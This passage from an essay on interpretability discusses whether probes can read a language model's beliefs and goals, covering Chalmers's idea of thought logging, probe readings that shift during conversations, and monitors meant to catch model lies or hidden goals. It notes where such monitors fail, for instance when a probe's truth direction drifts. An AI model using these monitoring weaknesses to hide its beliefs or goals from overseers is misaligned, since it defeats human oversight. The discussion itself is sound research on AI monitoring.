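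Beliefs might also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that linear representations of what is factual can shift within a conversation, so a probe may classify a statement as true at the start and as false later. This has at least three possible explanations. The model's belief may have changed, the model may have taken on a role that the conversation suggests, or the direction the probe uses may no longer represent truth.

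When a probe's readings change during a conversation, researchers could look for the reason by training a new probe on activations from late in the conversation. If the new probe sorts the statements as the old one did at the start, the information has probably moved to another direction. If it doesn't, they could ask the model to drop any role and check whether the earlier readings return. A real change of mind should also affect the model's plans and advice, not just its answers to direct questions.

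Until someone has made such checks, it is risky to use a probe trained on isolated statements to monitor long conversations. The shift alone doesn't show that models lack beliefs, because people also change their minds during conversations. Chalmers suggests treating unstable cases like "in-between believing" in humans, where someone has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context.

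### Logging every thought

Chalmers's goal of thought logging is more ambitious than finding out whether a model believes a particular statement. A thought logger would take the computational facts about a system, and perhaps some facts about its environment, and output the system's attitudes over time. A short log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

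A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, since someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active attitudes, or only the most important ones. He also wants the log to record the system's reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

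Chalmers credits probing with reading whole propositions and allowing tests of whether the model uses the information a probe finds, but it falls well short of a thought log. Researchers must choose the propositions in advance and know which of them are true. He also points out that probes detect belief-like states, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals without independent information about the system's goals.

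This matters because a proposition that is harmless as a belief can be alarming as a goal. In Chalmers's example, a system represents members of some group being denied loans. It may believe that this often happens, or it may be trying to make it happen.

Chalmers wrote this in January 2025, and newer methods have eased some of these limits. The output of activation oracles and natural language autoencoders can include things that nobody thought to ask about, though it often includes made-up details too. Researchers can also get labels for goals by training a model to pursue a known goal, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. They then have to show that a probe trained on such models works on goals that arose in some other way.

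### Attitudes without minds

Some critics would reject the project because they argue that beliefs are mental states and language models have no minds. Chalmers replies that interpreters can use "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. For example, we can explain why a thermostat turns on the heating by saying that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70, without deciding whether it has beliefs or desires. We could similarly talk about a language model's goals, its probabilities and how it represents the world.

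Looking for generalised beliefs lets research continue without settling whether language models have minds, and it fits the working definition of belief used here. But finding a generalised belief shows less than finding a belief in the full sense, because even a thermostat can have something like a generalised belief. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal.

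### Which doubts could better tools remove?

Better tools and data could answer several of these doubts. They could show whether a reading changes with the stakes, whether one representation influences every character, and what happens to that representation during a conversation. Getting labels for goals and building decoders that produce less made-up content are hard but ordinary research problems too. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades, but he thinks partial progress is possible much sooner.

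No measurement, not even a perfect record of a model's activations and behaviour, can settle whether a belief must come from training that rewards truth, whether believing is just a pattern of behaviour, or which of two equally good interpretations is correct.

People who only want a monitor that catches lies can ignore the disagreement, but the definition of belief matters more to someone asking whether a model can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on one common view, harming someone involves frustrating their desires, and that on an interpretivist theory, nothing has desires unless it also has beliefs.
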